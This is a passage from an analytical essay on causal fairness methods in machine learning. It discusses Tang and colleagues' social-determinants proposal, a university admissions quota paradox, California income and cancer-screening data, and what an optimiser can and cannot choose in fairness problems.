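Opening a clinic changes Cⱼ for everyone in the neighbourhood at once, without requiring anyone's race to change. The analyst can therefore study the clinic's effect even if she thinks neighbourhood is part of race, as long as she does not claim to have isolated the effect of race.

Bynum and colleagues (2021) propose choosing interventions that reduce a disparity. In the disease example, suppose free clinics would lower the risk by 10 percentage points for everyone with a low childhood income, and closing the clinics that white families use would raise the risk by 4 points for all white adults.

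| Policy | Rate for Black adults | Rate for white adults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% | 14.5% | 12.5 points |
| Give Black families the incomes of white families | 23% | 14.5% | 8.5 points |
| Open free clinics for people with low childhood incomes | 20% | 11.5% | 8.5 points |
| Close the clinics that white families use | 27% | 18.5% | 8.5 points |

All three policies reduce the gap by the same amount. Free clinics look best because they lower the rate of disease in both groups, but a program that ranked policies only by the gap would rate all three equally. If it also ranked them by cost, closing clinics might come first. A researcher can prevent this by requiring that nobody become worse off or by counting everyone who gets ill. She has to choose that rule herself, because the size of the gap does not determine whether a policy is acceptable.

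The model is also limited to the policies the researcher tests. If these don't include cleaning up a factory that pollutes the neighbourhood, the model cannot select that policy. Families may also respond to a policy in ways that the equation does not include. For example, a free clinic could make a neighbourhood more attractive and raise rents, forcing out some of the families it was meant to help.

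### Measuring conditions instead of protected attributes

Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should measure structural injustice through *social determinants*, which are conditions that people in the same place or institution share, such as school funding or pollution. On their definition, a social determinant has to meet three conditions:

1. It describes a context, such as a neighbourhood or a school, and not an individual.
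2. Its differences between contexts are largely due to social forces such as investment and policy.
3. If it is an average over a group of people, the boundaries of the group do not depend on those people's characteristics.

A zip code does not count because it is only a label. Tang and colleagues say that nobody can improve a zip code, but a government can improve the schools or the air within it. The racial composition of a zip code area does count, but that of a district on the historical redlining maps does not, because officials drew the districts according to who lived there. This exclusion seems odd for a measure of structural injustice, since those districts are a clear case of an institution creating racial disadvantage.

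Tang and colleagues consider the objection that the effects of race already include these conditions. An arrow from race to education, for instance, might stand for the poor funding of schools in Black neighbourhoods. They reply that changing race in such a model does not change the funding of any school. If the model includes funding as a mediator, path-specific methods treat it as a fixed consequence of race and not as something to improve. They add that a person's race is not a plausible cause of conditions such as pollution.

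This argument correctly describes what counterfactual and path-specific fairness calculate. But a causal diagram that contains school funding has other uses, because an analyst can also intervene on funding in it. And although the mortgage applicant's race did not cause the pollution in her neighbourhood, it may have affected whether she had to live there.

Many researchers lack the data to study such conditions. Tang and colleagues point out that the well-known data set for predicting incomes above $50,000, which Zanna and colleagues used to compare causal diagrams, contains no addresses. A newer collection of census data also omits them for most of its prediction tasks.

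### A quota and two regions

Tang and colleagues use a mathematical model of university admissions to argue that correcting for race alone can create new injustice. In the model, applicants come from either a rich region or a poor one, and minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor one. Within each region, minority and other applicants have the same distribution of scores, but scores are higher in the rich region. A selective university reserves a share of its places for minority applicants that is at least equal to their share of all applicants.

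Tang and colleagues prove that the quota makes non-minority applicants from the poor region meet a higher standard than minority applicants from the rich region, unless scores in the two regions differ enough. For them to differ enough, there must be some score that people reach much more often in the rich region than in the poor one, and the required ratio grows with the size of the quota. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox because the quota becomes more likely to cause this harm as the regions become more equal.

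Suppose the university has 42 places. Without a quota, it admits everyone who scores at least 80. With 20 places reserved for minority applicants, the cut-off falls to 70 for them and rises to 85 for everyone else. Minority applicants with scores in the 70s gain places, and other applicants with scores from 80 to just under 85 lose them.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted without the quota | Admitted with the quota |
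|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 80 | 4 | 12 |
| Minority, rich region | 20 | 3 | 8 |
| Other, poor region | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| Other, rich region | 200 | 30 | 20 |

The quota more than doubles the number of minority students from the rich region, while the number of non-minority students from the poor region falls from five to two. Tang and colleagues are right to worry about those students. But the poor region as a whole sends 14 students to the university instead of 9, because most minority applicants live there. By this measure, the quota reduces inequality between the regions.

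The paradox seems to require a university that treats the two regions separately, as well as the racial groups. If the university uses only one cut-off for each racial group, minority applicants cannot face the higher one under these assumptions, however unequal the regions are, because they have lower scores on average and the quota admits at least as large a share of them. The model leaves out racial discrimination within a region, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show that a policy based on region could replace one based on race.

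### Incomes and cancer screening

Tang and colleagues used the 2023 US census survey to compare the incomes of African American women across areas of California with at least 100,000 residents. The women's median annual income was $38,000 in areas with little deprivation, $23,800 in areas with a medium level and $18,800 in the most deprived areas. People of the same race and sex can therefore be in very different economic positions. The figures do not show that the areas caused the difference, because women with higher incomes can afford to live in less deprived areas. A deprivation index also ranks areas by socioeconomic disadvantage, so we would expect lower incomes in deprived areas.

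Tang and colleagues' other example is breast cancer screening in an American healthcare system that follows the same guideline everywhere. They analysed about 54,000 screening records from 2012 to 2022. On average, white women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later than white women in rich areas. They think the difference is consistent with barriers such as poor transport or limited access to care.

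Tang and colleagues then ran a simulation with 100,000 people in each region and 10,000 screenings. When all the screenings went to the poor region and followed that region's existing pattern of ages, about 1,367 led to early detection. With the rich region's age pattern, the number was about 1,461, an increase of 7%. The simulation assumes that women in the poor region could start screening earlier, but does not specify what would make this possible, such as a new clinic, a bus route or paid time off work. They say that the simulation does not support causal claims about structural barriers.

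They define a protected attribute, which they call a sensitive attribute, as "an intrinsic attribute of the individual" that law or ethics protects from discrimination. This keeps racism in neighbourhoods and institutions separate from race, but it brings back the idea that race is something a person simply has, which also conflicts with the view of race that Hanna and colleagues defend. Hanna and colleagues also warn against replacing race with other measures of disadvantage. Two scholars had proposed using machine learning to create race-like categories from patterns of segregation, and Hanna and colleagues replied that race still has power in society and that such categories might not work for schools or courts. The same concern applies to replacing race with social determinants. If a doctor treats Black and white patients from the same street differently, a study that compares only streets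 will not detect the difference.

### What an optimiser would do

An *optimiser* is a program that searches for the best option according to a stated measure. The fairness definitions and the proposals to change conditions give it different problems to solve. With f for a predictor, p for a policy, ε for the amount of unfairness allowed and B for the budget, the two problems are:

- choose f to minimise the prediction error, while keeping the unfair effect of A on f below ε
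- choose p to minimise a disparity, while keeping the cost of p below B

When the problem is to choose a predictor, schools and clinics stay fixed however strict the fairness requirement is. This is the clearest sense in which causal fairness methods treat institutions as background.

| Aim | What changes | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Make predictions insensitive to A | The predictor | What to do about the conditions that produced the difference |
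| Block the unfair paths | The predictor | Which paths are unfair, and who should change the conditions along them |
| Equalise a mediator | The distribution of the mediator in the model | A policy that would equalise it |
| Reduce a disparity | The chosen policy | Which policies to consider, which disparity matters, and whether anyone may become worse off |
| Improve social determinants | Conditions such as schools and clinics | Which conditions to improve first, and what to do about racism among people who share them |

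Changing a predictor can still affect conditions. If a lender approves more mortgages in a poor neighbourhood, more families there will own houses, and the neighbourhood may attract shops and investment. The lender could also do harm by approving people who cannot repay. To tell which result is more likely, an analyst would need a model of what happens after the decision, and the fairness definitions do not require one.

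A city that asked an optimiser to dismantle structural inequality would first have to define success. Mortgage approval rates could be equal in a city where Black and white families still live apart and own houses of very different value. The city would also have to decide who should pay, whether people are owed something for past losses, and how to stop later governments or lenders from rebuilding the inequality. A causal model can help predict the results of these decisions, but people have to make them. Hanna and colleagues think researchers should start from the injustices that oppressed groups themselves identify, which would at least affect the choice of outcomes and policies in the model.

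Critics and defenders of causal models can agree on part of this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Hu, Malinsky, Tolbert, Nabi and Loftus, argues that introducing a prediction system is a policy change, which researchers should judge by its effects on people's lives. It warns that a system may only make an existing policy more efficient, or help to justify cuts that keep resources scarce. If a city has 100 housing vouchers and 1,000 families who need one, even a perfectly fair predictor will leave 900 families without. Adding vouchers might do more good than improving how the city chooses who gets them.

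In 2017, New Jersey introduced a bail reform under which an algorithmic risk assessment advises judges, who still make the final decision. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention fell by 67% afterwards, but caution that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider movements for reform.

Some critics would reject the choice a risk assessment presents. Hanna and colleagues quote J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who argues that people should oppose putting human beings in cages at all, not only contest how algorithms define protected groups. An optimiser could reduce the effect of race on detention scores to zero, but it could recommend releasing everyone only if its designers had included that option.
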